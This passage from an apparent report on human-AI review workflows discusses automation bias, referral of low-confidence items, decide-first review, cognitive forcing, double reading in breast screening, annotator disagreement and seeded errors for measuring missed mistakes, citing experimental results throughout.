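Suppose the people who receive the 200 items see the machine's suggestions and behave like the reviewers in the first example of the net effect, who gained 10 percentage points from a right suggestion and lost 20 from a wrong one. Then

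Net effect = 0.64 × 0.10 − 0.36 × 0.20 = −0.008

The suggestions lower the reviewers' accuracy by 0.8 points, from 76.0% to 75.2%. The same formula gives a gain of 7.6 points with the headline figure of 92%, so a manager who used that figure would wrongly conclude that the suggestions help.

Referring these items to reviewers is still worthwhile, because people are more accurate than the machine on them with or without suggestions. Over all 1,000 items, referral raises accuracy from 92% to 94.2% if reviewers see the suggestions and to 94.4% if they don't.

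Real reviewers may behave differently on hard items. They may get fewer right on their own, which leaves fewer correct answers for a wrong suggestion to change. They may also find it harder to recognise a wrong suggestion, or they may check more carefully because they know the machine was unsure.

### How people handle referred items

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested people on questions about academic subjects, factual claims, long texts and deception. The OpenAI language model GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, but only 37.7% of a subset on which its confidence was lowest. People recruited online got 28.4% of that subset right without help, and 38.3% when they saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations.

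The suggestions raised participants' accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right. When it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. Unlike in the invented example, wrong suggestions did no detectable harm, probably because participants rarely knew the answers to these questions anyway. The second suggestion could also be right when the first was wrong, though participants tended to favour the first even then.

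With help, people were about as accurate as the model alone, so a company would have gained almost nothing by paying them to answer these questions, though experts might have added more. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the test questions. Xu and colleagues' best rule for choosing between the person's answer and the model's raised overall accuracy by 0.4 points, too little for a study of this size to distinguish from chance.

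Referral also requires the machine's confidence to be lower when it is wrong. On the deception questions, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so a confidence threshold would have referred those questions more or less at random.

If suggestions don't help on referred items, the system can hide them and tell reviewers that it is leaving the decision to them. Designers often assume that reviewers then decide as they would have without a machine. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians, mostly doctors. The clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of these.

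The clinicians first judged three cases without AI. In the next six, one group saw the AI's prediction for every condition. For the other group, the researchers hid all the wrong predictions and a few right ones, and showed the message "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers only the conditions whose predictions the researchers hid from the second group.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden, with the message |
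|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment withheld when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the rise in needless treatment but not the rise in missed treatment. Clinicians may have thought the message meant the AI had found nothing, although they had to confirm beforehand that they understood it didn't. The predictions still shown may also have drawn their attention to the other conditions. Clinicians always reviewed the cases without AI first, so tiredness could also explain some of the missed treatments.

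Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice and by 2 points among those who had. This suggests training might help, but the researchers did not test the difference statistically, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

An earlier experiment, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), had a more encouraging result. Participants judged images that a model had deferred on, selected so that the model was right on half of them. They were right 60.4% of the time when told that the model had deferred and 57.4% when not told. The researchers think being told this made people concentrate harder. Seeing the model's prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.

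The experiments may differ because of the number of questions per item. Jabbour and colleagues note that participants in the image experiment saw either all of the AI's output or none, while clinicians in their own experiment saw predictions for some conditions and a message for others. A hospital that wants to hide predictions should therefore test what its doctors do when only part of the output is missing. It would also choose which predictions to hide less reliably than the researchers, who used the true diagnoses, which a hospital would not have in advance.

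### Three reasons for conflicting answers

When a reviewer disagrees with the machine or with another reviewer, the item may lack information that they need. It may have one right answer that is hard to find. Or it may ask a question on which informed people differ. The best way to handle the item depends on which of these it is:

| Source of the conflict | Example from a company's customer messages | What another reviewer adds | Good outcome |
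|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | "It's broken again", with no product named | Another guess | Someone asks the customer, or records that the item can't be settled |
| Hard item with one right answer | A fault described in technical terms that only an engineer would understand | The right answer, if the reviewer is an engineer | A specialist decides |
| Informed people differ | Whether an angry complaint is abusive | A better picture of how opinion divides | The company records several people's answers |

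Forcing a single answer does harm in two of these cases. In the first, it records a guess as a fact, and in the third, it discards a reasonable opinion. In the second, the company needs a single answer, so recording a split vote would leave the work unfinished.

Disagreement between models is a useful sign of one of these problems. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with one another on 93% of the texts on which several language models agreed, and on 60% of the texts on which the models disagreed. A company could therefore refer items on which models disagree, but it couldn't tell from the disagreement alone whether an item needs more information, a specialist or several opinions.

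Annotators sometimes disagree because their guidelines lack an instruction. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) examined labels for evaluative language, such as praise and criticism. The researchers concluded that guidelines must state whether to mark explicit evaluations, implied ones or both. An annotator who marks only explicit praise will disagree with one who marks both, even if they understand the text the same way. A clearer rule would remove that conflict, though the researchers think several answers would remain plausible for some texts.

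The labels were also hard to assess because annotators had labelled whole sentences without marking which words they had in mind. If annotators mark the words too, an adjudicator can see whether two annotators disagree about the same phrase or were looking at different phrases.

### Masked faces and stated accuracy

Matching a masked face to another photograph combines the first two problems. Whether the two show the same person has one right answer, but much of the evidence is missing. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) tested whether masks make people rely more on an algorithm. They asked 150 people how certain they were that each of 12 pairs of photographs showed the same person. About two thirds also saw a random label, "SAME PERSON" or "DIFFERENT PEOPLE", presented as an algorithm's decision. For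 half of this group, a digital mask covered the lower part of one face.

The researchers measured the labels' influence on the *criterion*, which is how much resemblance people need to see before they answer "same person". The criterion was higher under the "different" label than under the "same" label, by 0.21 standard deviations without masks and 0.45 with them. On masked pairs of different people, participants wrongly answered "same person" 33% of the time when the label was "same" and 13% when it wasn't.

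When labels were shown, accuracy fell from about 80% without masks to between 63% and 70% with masks, but people were just as confident. Reviewers may therefore not notice that an item has become harder or that they are relying more on the machine.

In a second experiment with 497 people, participants who judged masked faces were told that the algorithm was right either 65% or 95% of the time. The shift was 0.16 for those told 65% and 0.25 for those told 95%. Stating the accuracy probably made people less ready to follow the labels, but only the 0.16 was significantly lower than the 0.45 in the first experiment. This comparison is also across two experiments, because the second had no group that saw masked faces and labels without a stated accuracy.

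The statement did not make people more accurate. The labels were actually right half the time, so by following them less, people avoided some errors but also lost some right answers. If an algorithm really were right 95% of the time, following it less would increase errors.

If a company tells reviewers how accurate its machine is, it should give the accuracy for the items they see, which is 64% in the referral example. Showing "92% accurate" beside a referred item would encourage reviewers to trust the suggestions when they have most reason to doubt them.

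### Suggestions where informed people differ

When a question has several defensible answers, suggestions can make reviewers agree without making anyone more accurate. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, studied this in a pilot with 18 annotators and 180 annotation sessions. The annotators watched surveillance-style videos, marked when each event began and ended, named the event and classified it as normal or abnormal. Each person labelled five videos unaided and five others with a model's suggested events on screen. Six people annotated each of the 30 videos.

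Suggestions cut the average time per video from 190 to 146 seconds, or 23% (95% confidence interval 12% to 33%). Thirteen of the 18 annotators worked faster with them.

Annotators also agreed with each other more. The measure of agreement, on which 1 means identical annotations and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, rose from 0.62 to 0.67. The researchers broke this down further:

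- The spread of annotators' start times for the same event fell by 27%, and the spread of end times by 42%.
- The number of events they marked in a video varied more with suggestions than without.
- The variety of event names hardly changed, and the variety of normal and abnormal labels fell only slightly.

Most of the added agreement therefore seems to be about timing. That is probably harmless, since few users of the data would care whether a fight began at the tenth second or the eleventh. Annotators also accepted only 24% of the suggestions unchanged. They renamed or reclassified half and changed the normal/abnormal label on 32%.

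This is weaker evidence than it appears that people kept their own opinions. The variety measure reflects how mixed the labels are, not which labels people chose, so it would stay the same if suggestions turned a two-to-one split for "normal" into a two-to-one split for "abnormal". Annotators also never deleted a suggested event, so they may have adjusted events that they would not have marked by themselves. In 25 of the 30 videos, their events fitted the model's own way of grouping images better when they had suggestions.

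The researchers also compared each annotation with a consensus of the six people who had labelled that video, and the match was about as close with suggestions (0.64) as without (0.63). But that consensus included annotations made with suggestions. If the suggestions had influenced those annotators, the consensus would have moved in the same direction and hidden part of the effect. A consensus of only unaided annotators would be a better test. Gutiérrez and colleagues caution that their results don't prove that all meaningful disagreement survived.

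Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, found a clearer loss of disagreement. Annotators labelled social media comments about the housing market for the writer's level of concern, which factors affected affordability and what the writer thought made matters better or worse. They labelled one set of comments unaided, then corrected a language model's labels on another set. Agreement was much higher when they corrected the model's labels, and they also used the labels in significantly different proportions and combinations.

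Francis and colleagues conclude that pre-annotation erodes human subjectivity. Differences between the two sets of comments are unlikely to explain the change in the annotators' labels, because the model's own labels showed no similar change. Practice is harder to rule out, because the annotators always worked unaided first and may have come to share an understanding of the categories.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, by Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, supports that conclusion. In its experiment with 350 annotators, suggestions changed the distribution of labels in subjective tasks. The video annotators may have kept more of their differences because so many suggestions needed correction. A comment about rising rents can be read in several ways, so someone shown a plausible reading has no obvious mistake to correct. A company that wants to know how opinion is divided should therefore collect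 unaided answers from at least some of its reviewers, because a dataset of only assisted answers may overstate agreement.

### A second reviewer who sees the same suggestion

For items with one right answer, a common safeguard is to have two people judge each item and send disagreements to an adjudicator. This works only if the two tend to make different mistakes. If both see the same wrong suggestion, it can lead them to the same mistake. They then agree, and the item never reaches the adjudicator.

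The 200 referred items from the invented example show how much this can matter. Assume they are yes-or-no questions and that, apart from the suggestion's influence, the two reviewers make mistakes independently.

| Who sees the suggestion | Items on which both give the same wrong answer | Items that go to the adjudicator |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers | 26 | 47 |
| One reviewer | 18 | 61 |
| Neither | 14 | 67 |

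Hiding the suggestion from the second reviewer removes about eight shared errors and sends 14 more items to the adjudicator. A hospital would probably accept the extra adjudication, but a company that sorts messages might not. In practice, both reviewers may find the same items difficult, which would increase the shared errors in every row.

The best evidence that one reviewer's answer affects another's comes from breast screening. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, the European standard is for two readers to examine each mammogram and a third to settle disagreements. Reporting systems in the United Kingdom let the second reader look up the first reader's decision.

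*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms, each read by two readers who did not know each other's decisions. The first reader's decisions led to 2,928 recalls for further tests and 616 detected cancers. The second reader recalled another 612 women whom the first had cleared, of whom 82 had cancer. A second reader who simply followed the first would have missed those 82 cancers but avoided 530 needless recalls.

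*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* examined how seeing the first reader's decision affects the second reader, using data on 1,119,191 women from 43 English screening centres. If the first reader had recalled a woman, the second was more likely to recall her too when they could see that decision. When both readers recall a woman, her case skips the third reader, who might have prevented a needless recall. When the second reader could not see the first decision, the odds of recall were about 8% lower, and 22.1% of recalled women had cancer instead of 20.6%. Cancer detection did not clearly differ.

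The centres did not adopt their procedures at random, so other differences between them could have contributed. *Service and clinical impacts* also cites research in which readers who worked blind recalled more women, not fewer. Arbitration may explain the contradiction. If a clinic recalls every woman whom either reader wants to recall, independent readers will produce more recalls. In the English data, a third reader settled every disagreement and could reject many of the proposed recalls.

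The same reasoning applies to systematic reviews, where two people often screen each publication. If both work from the same machine ranking, both may dismiss a relevant publication near the bottom. In a fingerprint laboratory, an examiner who verifies a colleague's identification may know the colleague's conclusion and see the candidate at the top of the same list. The mammography figures can't show how large the effect would be in either job, but hiding the earlier answers and the ranking from the second person could reduce it in both.

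### What the adjudicator sees

An adjudicator who sees the reviewers' conflicting answers knows what the dispute is about, which saves time. But she may side with the more senior reviewer or overlook the possibility that both are wrong. If she sees only the machine's answer, she is doing ordinary assisted review on items where the machine performs poorly.

An adjudicator who sees the machine's suggestion alongside the reviewers' answers may count the machine's answer twice. If one reviewer accepted the suggestion and the other, working unaided, disagreed, she sees two answers against one. In the invented example, this happens on about 44 of the 200 referred items. The machine is wrong on 26 of them, so an adjudicator who followed the majority would be right only 41% of the time. The first reviewer's agreement adds little evidence because the suggestion may have caused it, so the unaided reviewer's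 answer deserves more weight.

In this example, the machine's answer would not be a useful tie-breaker even if both reviewers had worked unaided. When they disagree on a referred item, the answer that matches the machine's is right about 49% of the time. If the machine were right on 92% of items and reviewers behaved the same way, that figure would be about 86%. An adjudicator therefore needs to know which reviewers saw the machine's suggestion and how accurate the machine is on referred items.

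The person who settles disagreements between two reviewers needs to be able to leave an item unresolved. If she can only pick one of their answers, she will have to guess when information is missing and choose a side when informed people disagree.

### Rare targets

In the study of 99,013 mammograms, readers found cancer in about seven of every 1,000 screens, so a reader may clear well over a hundred healthy images between cancers. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. After a long run of correct rejections, a reviewer may stop searching sooner or need stronger evidence before answering "yes".

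A reader who needs stronger evidence before reporting a cancer has a higher criterion. Suppose she detects 80% of cancers and the strength of the visible evidence follows a bell curve. If her criterion rises by 0.45 standard deviations, as much as the labels shifted it for masked faces, she will detect only about 65%. The additional missed cancers would barely lower her overall accuracy, because more than 99% of the mammograms are cancer-free.

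Jacob Beck found that people labeling hate speech became slightly less likely to label a statement as hateful or offensive as the task went on. They may have adopted a stricter standard for what counts as hateful or offensive, but tiredness or practice could also explain the change, and fewer such labels don't necessarily mean more mistakes.

Referral can make targets less rare among the cases people review. Suppose that 70 of 10,000 mammograms show cancer and that a machine clears 8,000, including seven with cancer. The remaining 2,000 contain 63 cancers, so readers see cancer in about one in 32 images instead of one in 143. They may detect a larger share of the cancers they see, but nobody will look at the seven that the machine cleared.

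Suggestions can also help directly. Mueller and colleagues (2024) report that their error-free face recognition program helped people judge mismatched faces when these were rare. Real programs make errors, which are also rare and which reviewers must then find. In the referral example, only one in 100 of the items that the machine settled by itself is wrong. A person who audits 100 of these items has a 37% chance of finding no error, and each right answer gives her another reason to expect that the next one will be right.

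The rarity of cancer also makes the problem hard to study. Most experiments include extra cancers, which removes the long runs of healthy images whose effect researchers would need to measure. At the natural rate, a study would need about 7,000 mammograms to include 50 cancers.

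## Procedures that make reviewers check for themselves

An employer who wants reviewers to keep checking even when the machine is nearly always right can change the order of the work, slow it down, warn reviewers, hold them accountable for their decisions, or plant errors for them to find. Most of these measures take time, and some also make reviewers reject correct suggestions.

### Deciding before seeing the suggestion

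In *decide-first review*, reviewers record their own answer before seeing the machine's, then keep or change it. They can't copy a suggestion without looking at the item, and the suggestion can't influence their first look. The procedure also leaves a record of first answers, which Raees and Papangelis note that researchers need to count switches to the machine's answer.

The main drawback of having reviewers decide first is the extra time. The reviewer in the earlier invented example took 60 seconds per item unaided and 39.5 seconds with suggestions, of which she accepted 90%. If she decides first, she spends the full 60 seconds and then perhaps another five comparing her answer with the machine's. That is about 25 seconds longer than ordinary assisted review, and longer than working alone. Decide-first review therefore saves no time, so its benefit has to come from preventing errors.

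Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether it matters if people judge criminal cases before or after seeing an AI's rating. The 150 participants, all from Spain, each read three cases. Each case had seven witness statements, which all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, agreeing with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicting them in the third. One group of 74 judged the probability of guilt as high, medium or low before seeing the AI's rating, which they then confirmed or modified. The other 76 confirmed or modified the rating first and then gave their own judgement.

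In the third case, 66.2% of the people who judged first gave the answer the witnesses supported, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the wrong rating. This is good evidence that the wrong rating did harm, but it doesn't show that decide-first review prevents the harm, because the people who judged first had not yet seen the rating. Once they had, only 43.2% of them were right. The other group had scored 34.2% when confirming or modifying the rating, and the difference was not statistically significant.

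Only ten of the 74 people who judged first adopted the AI's wrong rating outright, which means 32 settled on "medium". The researchers counted "medium" as wrong because the evidence pointed clearly one way. But someone who thinks a defendant is probably innocent, and then learns that an AI rated him probably guilty, may see "medium" as a fair compromise.

A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers from several countries, used clearer witness statements and nine cases, three of which had wrong AI ratings. This time participants gave their own judgement on a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, and people who had seen the wrong rating put it at 28. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 for those who judged first and 71 for the others. The people who judged first again lost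 their advantage once they saw the ratings. At that point, 31.3% of them were right in all three misleading cases, compared with 29.5% of the other group.

Agudo and colleagues suggest letting people decide, using the AI only to warn them of possible mistakes, and having someone else settle disagreements. They did not test this arrangement.

In a newer experiment, deciding first also improved final answers. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly divided 240 student teachers at a Chinese university into three groups. They read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. An answer counted as right only if both matched the experts' choice. Two groups received recommendations that were labelled as AI-generated, and half of the recommendations were wrong.

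| | Decided first | Saw the recommendation first |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, right recommendation | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Right answers, wrong recommendation | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied both parts of a wrong recommendation | 25.8% | 46.8% |

When the AI's recommendations were wrong, the student teachers who decided first did about as well as the third group, which worked without AI. The one-point difference with correct recommendations was well within chance, but the 95% confidence interval includes a loss of roughly 12 points, so deciding first may still substantially reduce their performance when the AI is right.

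People who decided first corrected a wrong answer on 19.5% of the items with right recommendations, and abandoned a right answer on 10.3% of the items with wrong ones. For each scenario, about half of the group saw a right recommendation, so first answers should have been equally accurate on both kinds of item. The published figures are consistent with that only if people also changed many answers against the advice. Some of the changes after a recommendation were therefore probably due to people rethinking their answers rather than following the advice.

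Yan did not preregister the analysis, and the same panel of experts checked both the answer key and the recommendations. As beginners, the student teachers may also have been more willing than experienced professionals to give up a first answer.

### When the first answer becomes an anchor

A reviewer who records an answer before seeing the machine's may look for evidence that supports her own, or be reluctant to reopen an item she considered finished. Her own answer becomes the anchor, and it can keep her from adopting the machine's answer whether that answer is right or wrong.

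Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found this among 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and reported which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI gave its confidence for every finding and put a red flag beside those that reached 60%. Eleven radiologists saw this output from the start, and the other eight saw it only after making their own initial decisions.

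The eight radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those on which they disagreed with the AI. Yet the AI was right on 94% of findings and the radiologists on 90%. Because a finding is either present or absent, one side is right in every disagreement. The published figures imply that the AI was right in about two thirds of the disagreements that remained, so the radiologists would have made fewer errors if they had changed their answers more often.

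The flags strongly influenced the radiologists who saw the output from the start. They reported 20% of the findings just below the 60% threshold and 48% of those just above it. The decide-first group reported 25% and 40%. Since this group rarely revised an answer, most of its 15-point rise must come from the X-rays. The flags therefore seem to have added about 13 points in the other group. The effect was concentrated on less serious findings. The two groups reported flagged findings that needed immediate care about equally often (67% and 65%).

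On findings where experts seldom disagree, accuracy was as follows:

| | Decided first | Saw the AI's output first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 94% | 96% |
| AI wrong | 66% | 62% |

If these small differences are real, deciding first lowers accuracy by two percentage points when the AI is right and raises it by four when the AI is wrong. It would then raise overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong on more than a third of findings, and this AI was wrong far less often.

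To the researchers' surprise, both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, though with so few radiologists, the true difference could still be more than a minute in either direction. The radiologists who decided first often spent little time on the AI's output, so they may have taken no longer on average partly because they ignored it. They found the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion (6% against 11%).

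A first answer can influence an AI too. In the diagnosis trial *From Tool to Teammate*, an AI gave a second opinion after a clinician had answered. The researchers had instructed it to analyse the case independently before considering the clinician's answer, but they saw signs that the answer had influenced its analysis. A hospital that wants independent opinions should have the AI produce its answer before anyone enters the clinician's.

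### Delays, requests and alerts

Decide-first review is an example of *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts quick acceptance so that people have to think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists, pause for a "diagnostic time-out" or have to name an alternative before they accept a diagnosis.

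Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three such procedures. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly in 75% of meals. Participants either decided before seeing the AI's suggestion, clicked a button if they wanted to see it, or waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. In the comparison conditions, participants worked without AI or saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

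| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing procedures reduced over-reliance but did not significantly improve overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so these averages imply that when it was right, people were right about 72% of the time with an immediate suggestion and about 67% with forcing. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right more than about 79% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy.

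Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three procedures and pooled the results, so we can't tell from the experiment how well decide-first review works by itself. The benefit was clearest among people who said they enjoyed demanding thinking. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

Not every later test found a benefit. *AI Watchdog* (2026) mentions an experiment in which 373 participants assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing procedures failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations, particularly among people who did not enjoy thinking hard.

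In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested less demanding ways to withhold suggestions. Participants judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right on 92.5% of pairs. In one preregistered experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer automatically for half of the pairs and only on request for the rest. They requested it for 26.5% of those pairs, and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two halves.

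People seem to have asked for the AI's answer when they were unsure, and they then followed it more readily than when it appeared automatically. When they didn't ask, they avoided some of the AI's errors but also missed correct answers that would have fixed their own mistakes. Another experiment, which always showed the AI's answer but showed its similarity score only on request, also found no overall benefit.

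In the last experiment, 86 people decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. This saves much of the effort of comparing answers, because people saw no AI answer on about 85% of pairs. Their final accuracy was 93.2%, which was not significantly different from the 92.3% when people always saw the AI's answer. Both figures were significantly higher than unaided accuracy.

These alerts can't reveal an error that the person and the AI share. On 25.6% of the pairs that the AI got wrong, the participant had already given the same wrong answer, so no alert appeared. When an alert appeared on one of the other pairs that the AI got wrong, people kept their right answer 84% of the time. But overall they were right on only 62% of the pairs that the AI got wrong, compared with 72% when its answer was always on the screen. Seeing a doubtful answer beside the photographs may have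 made some people look again, whereas without an alert their first answer was final.

### Withholding answers and prompting reflection

A system can also withhold its answer, so that reviewers can't copy it, and give them other help instead. Google DeepMind's raters, for example, saw quotations without the AI's verdict. Xu and colleagues gave people parts of a question to work on without showing them the model's answers. On questions the model had answered correctly, people were right 35.8% of the time with this help, compared with 43.5% unaided and 60.9% when they saw the model's two most likely answers. On questions the model had got wrong, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of help.

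Prompts that ask people to reflect have had little effect. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), asking people to consider their own confidence did not significantly improve how well they relied on an AI, but showing them the AI's confidence did. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested whether showing a language model's analysis one step at a time would make participants think more critically when predicting people's incomes and whether offenders would reoffend. Neither this display nor one that showed the whole analysis at once significantly changed participants' accuracy or their reliance on the AI's prediction.

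### Warnings and notices of responsibility

A warning adds very little work, since reviewers need to read it only once. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a warning makes people check more, and whether more checking leads to better decisions. Ninety-three people, mostly psychology students, acted as personnel officers. In each of two tasks, they had up to ten minutes to choose the five best of ten applicants, using a screen that rated each applicant's suitability. Three errors were planted in the ratings for each task. Two applicants were rated highly although they lacked an essential qualification, and one was rated low because the system had not recognised an academic title.

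People could make a quick choice from the first page, but they could find the errors only by opening an applicant's details. The researchers recorded the pages, clicks and time at each level. One group received basic instructions. Another also read that such systems make errors and that checking was essential. A third read that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards.

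| | Basic instructions | Error warning | Responsibility notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first task | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds on interview records, second task | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Right applicants out of five, first task | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants out of five, second task | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The warning made people check more on some measures, but it did not significantly improve their choices. People who read it still rated their own decisions more highly than people given basic instructions did. A personnel department that judged a warning by how staff rated their own decisions would therefore overestimate its effect.

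Across all participants, those who opened more of the detailed pages tended to choose better applicants, with correlations of 0.49 in the first task and 0.34 in the second. This doesn't establish that checking caused the better choices, because people who are good at the task may also check more. The tasks were also easy. All groups chose more than four of the five right applicants, which left little room for any procedure to improve their choices.

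The responsibility notice had no significant effect on checking or choices. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people in an experiment already expect someone to evaluate them, so a notice adds little. They also showed some participants a single percentage for each applicant and others separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. People who saw the single percentage left the first page sooner but checked and chose about as well as the others.

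Other evidence is also discouraging. Clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice despite a warning, and telling people the machine's error rate didn't make them more accurate at judging masked faces.

### Training, feedback and accountability

People may rely less on a machine after experiencing its errors than after only reading about them. Kupfer and colleagues describe experiments on industrial process control in which people who encountered system errors during training relied on the system less afterwards. In a flight simulation, people who had learned about automation bias and been encouraged to verify the system did better than people who had only been reminded to verify it. Two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals.

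Training on errors can also lead reviewers to reject too many correct suggestions, for example if they practise on a machine that is wrong half the time and then work with one that is wrong 2% of the time. Training should therefore include correct suggestions that look doubtful as well as wrong ones, and the company should measure how often reviewers reject correct suggestions as well as how often they accept wrong ones.

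Feedback after every item can discourage reviewers from checking for themselves when the machine is usually right. Kokje and colleagues cite research by Fysh and Bindemann in which people learned after each pair of faces whether they had answered correctly. They relied on the advice more after it had repeatedly been right. This is sensible while the machine stays accurate, but it would leave them less prepared for a sudden run of errors. In most review jobs, nobody knows the right answer soon enough to give such feedback.

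Accountability goes further than the notice in the personnel experiment, because the reviewer actually has to justify her work to someone. In the earlier calculation of checking effort, accountability raises L, the reviewer's loss from an error, so checking becomes worthwhile on more items. According to Kupfer and colleagues, making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias in flight simulations.

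Some research has found that people did better when they were held accountable for how they reached a decision, but not when they were held accountable only for the outcome. A company that checks emissions figures could apply this by asking reviewers to mark the table cell they used, which takes a few seconds per item. Penalising reviewers for every wrong suggestion they accept might teach them to reject anything doubtful, including correct answers.

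### Measuring misses with seeded errors

A company can estimate undercorrection by mixing *seeded errors*, which are suggestions it already knows to be wrong, into its reviewers' ordinary work. The share of seeded errors that reviewers accept is an estimate of how often they let wrong suggestions through. Ordinary work alone can't provide this estimate, because the company doesn't know which suggestions were wrong.

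Suppose that reviewers accept 30 of 100 seeded errors. The estimate is 30%, and its uncertainty is

95% margin = 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.09

The true rate is therefore probably between 21% and 39%. Halving the margin takes four times as many seeded errors. With only 20 seeded errors, the margin would be about 20 percentage points, which makes it hard to rank individual reviewers. Even if one group of reviewers missed 30 of 100 errors and another missed 20 of 100, the difference could be due to chance.

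The calculation assumes that each seeded error is an independent test. If the 100 errors are split among ten reviewers with very different habits, the result predicts other reviewers' performance less reliably. For example, if reviewers' true miss rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the margin of error grows from 9 points to about 13.

The company can use the estimate to calculate how many real errors remain in its data. If the machine is wrong on 5% of 10,000 items, it makes 500 wrong suggestions, and reviewers probably miss between 105 and 195 of them. An expert would have to check about 2,000 items to find 100 natural errors for testing reviewers, so seeding errors takes much less work.

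The estimate is accurate only to the extent that the seeded errors resemble real ones. In the emissions experiment, reviewers caught most slips, such as confused digits, but missed most errors that could be spotted only by someone who knew the rules. A company that seeded only confused digits would conclude that its reviewers were careful, even though they were missing most errors involving the rules. It would do better to collect errors the machine has actually made and seed them in similar items.

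If the company seeds only wrong suggestions, a reviewer who rejects everything will get a perfect score. The company also needs to include suggestions verified as correct, so that it can measure overcorrection. It has to replace every seeded error before it releases the data, including those that reviewers missed. In a hospital, seeding errors in old cases is therefore safer than seeding them in the records of patients who are waiting for treatment.

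### How seeding may change behaviour

Adding 100 items with seeded errors to 1,000 items, of which the machine gets 50 wrong, raises the share of wrong suggestions from 5% to almost 14%. If reviewers notice, they may check more closely, and the measured miss rate will be lower than without seeding. Closer checking helps if the aim is to improve their work, but it makes the measured rate a poor estimate of the miss rate in periods without seeded errors.

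Seeing wrong suggestions may not be enough to have this effect. In the emissions experiment, three wrong suggestions at the start made no difference, but nobody pointed out the errors. Kupfer and colleagues propose building deliberate errors into decision software and pointing them out when users miss them. This would also give reviewers prompt feedback, because the company already knows the answers to the seeded items.

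None of the experiments described here compared the same work with and without continuous seeding. A company could test the effect of seeding by randomly assigning reviewers to two groups and giving one group ten seeded errors per 1,000 items and the other 100. Experts would then look for natural errors in a sample of each group's finished work. If the second group missed fewer natural errors, seeding would have changed how people check. Telling half of each group which seeded errors they had missed would show how much of the change came from feedback.

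### Errors prevented per minute added

The procedures are hard to compare because few experiments measured both the time a procedure added and the change in errors across all items, including those where the machine's suggestion was right.

| Procedure and experiment | Change in errors | Time added | Errors prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide-first, dog X-rays (Fogliato and colleagues) | 1 more per 100 findings, within chance | None detected | None |
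| Forcing procedures, meals (Buçinca and colleagues) | 1 fewer per 100 meals, within chance | Up to 30 seconds per meal for the waiting procedure | About 0.02 with the full wait |
| Error warning, applicants (Kupfer and colleagues) | No significant change | About 17 seconds on one type of page in the second task | None shown |
| Decide-first, defendants (Agudo and colleagues) | No significant change with the wrong rating on screen | Unknown | Can't be calculated |
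| Alerts on disagreement, faces (Kokje and colleagues) | 1 fewer per 100 pairs, within chance | Unknown | Can't be calculated |
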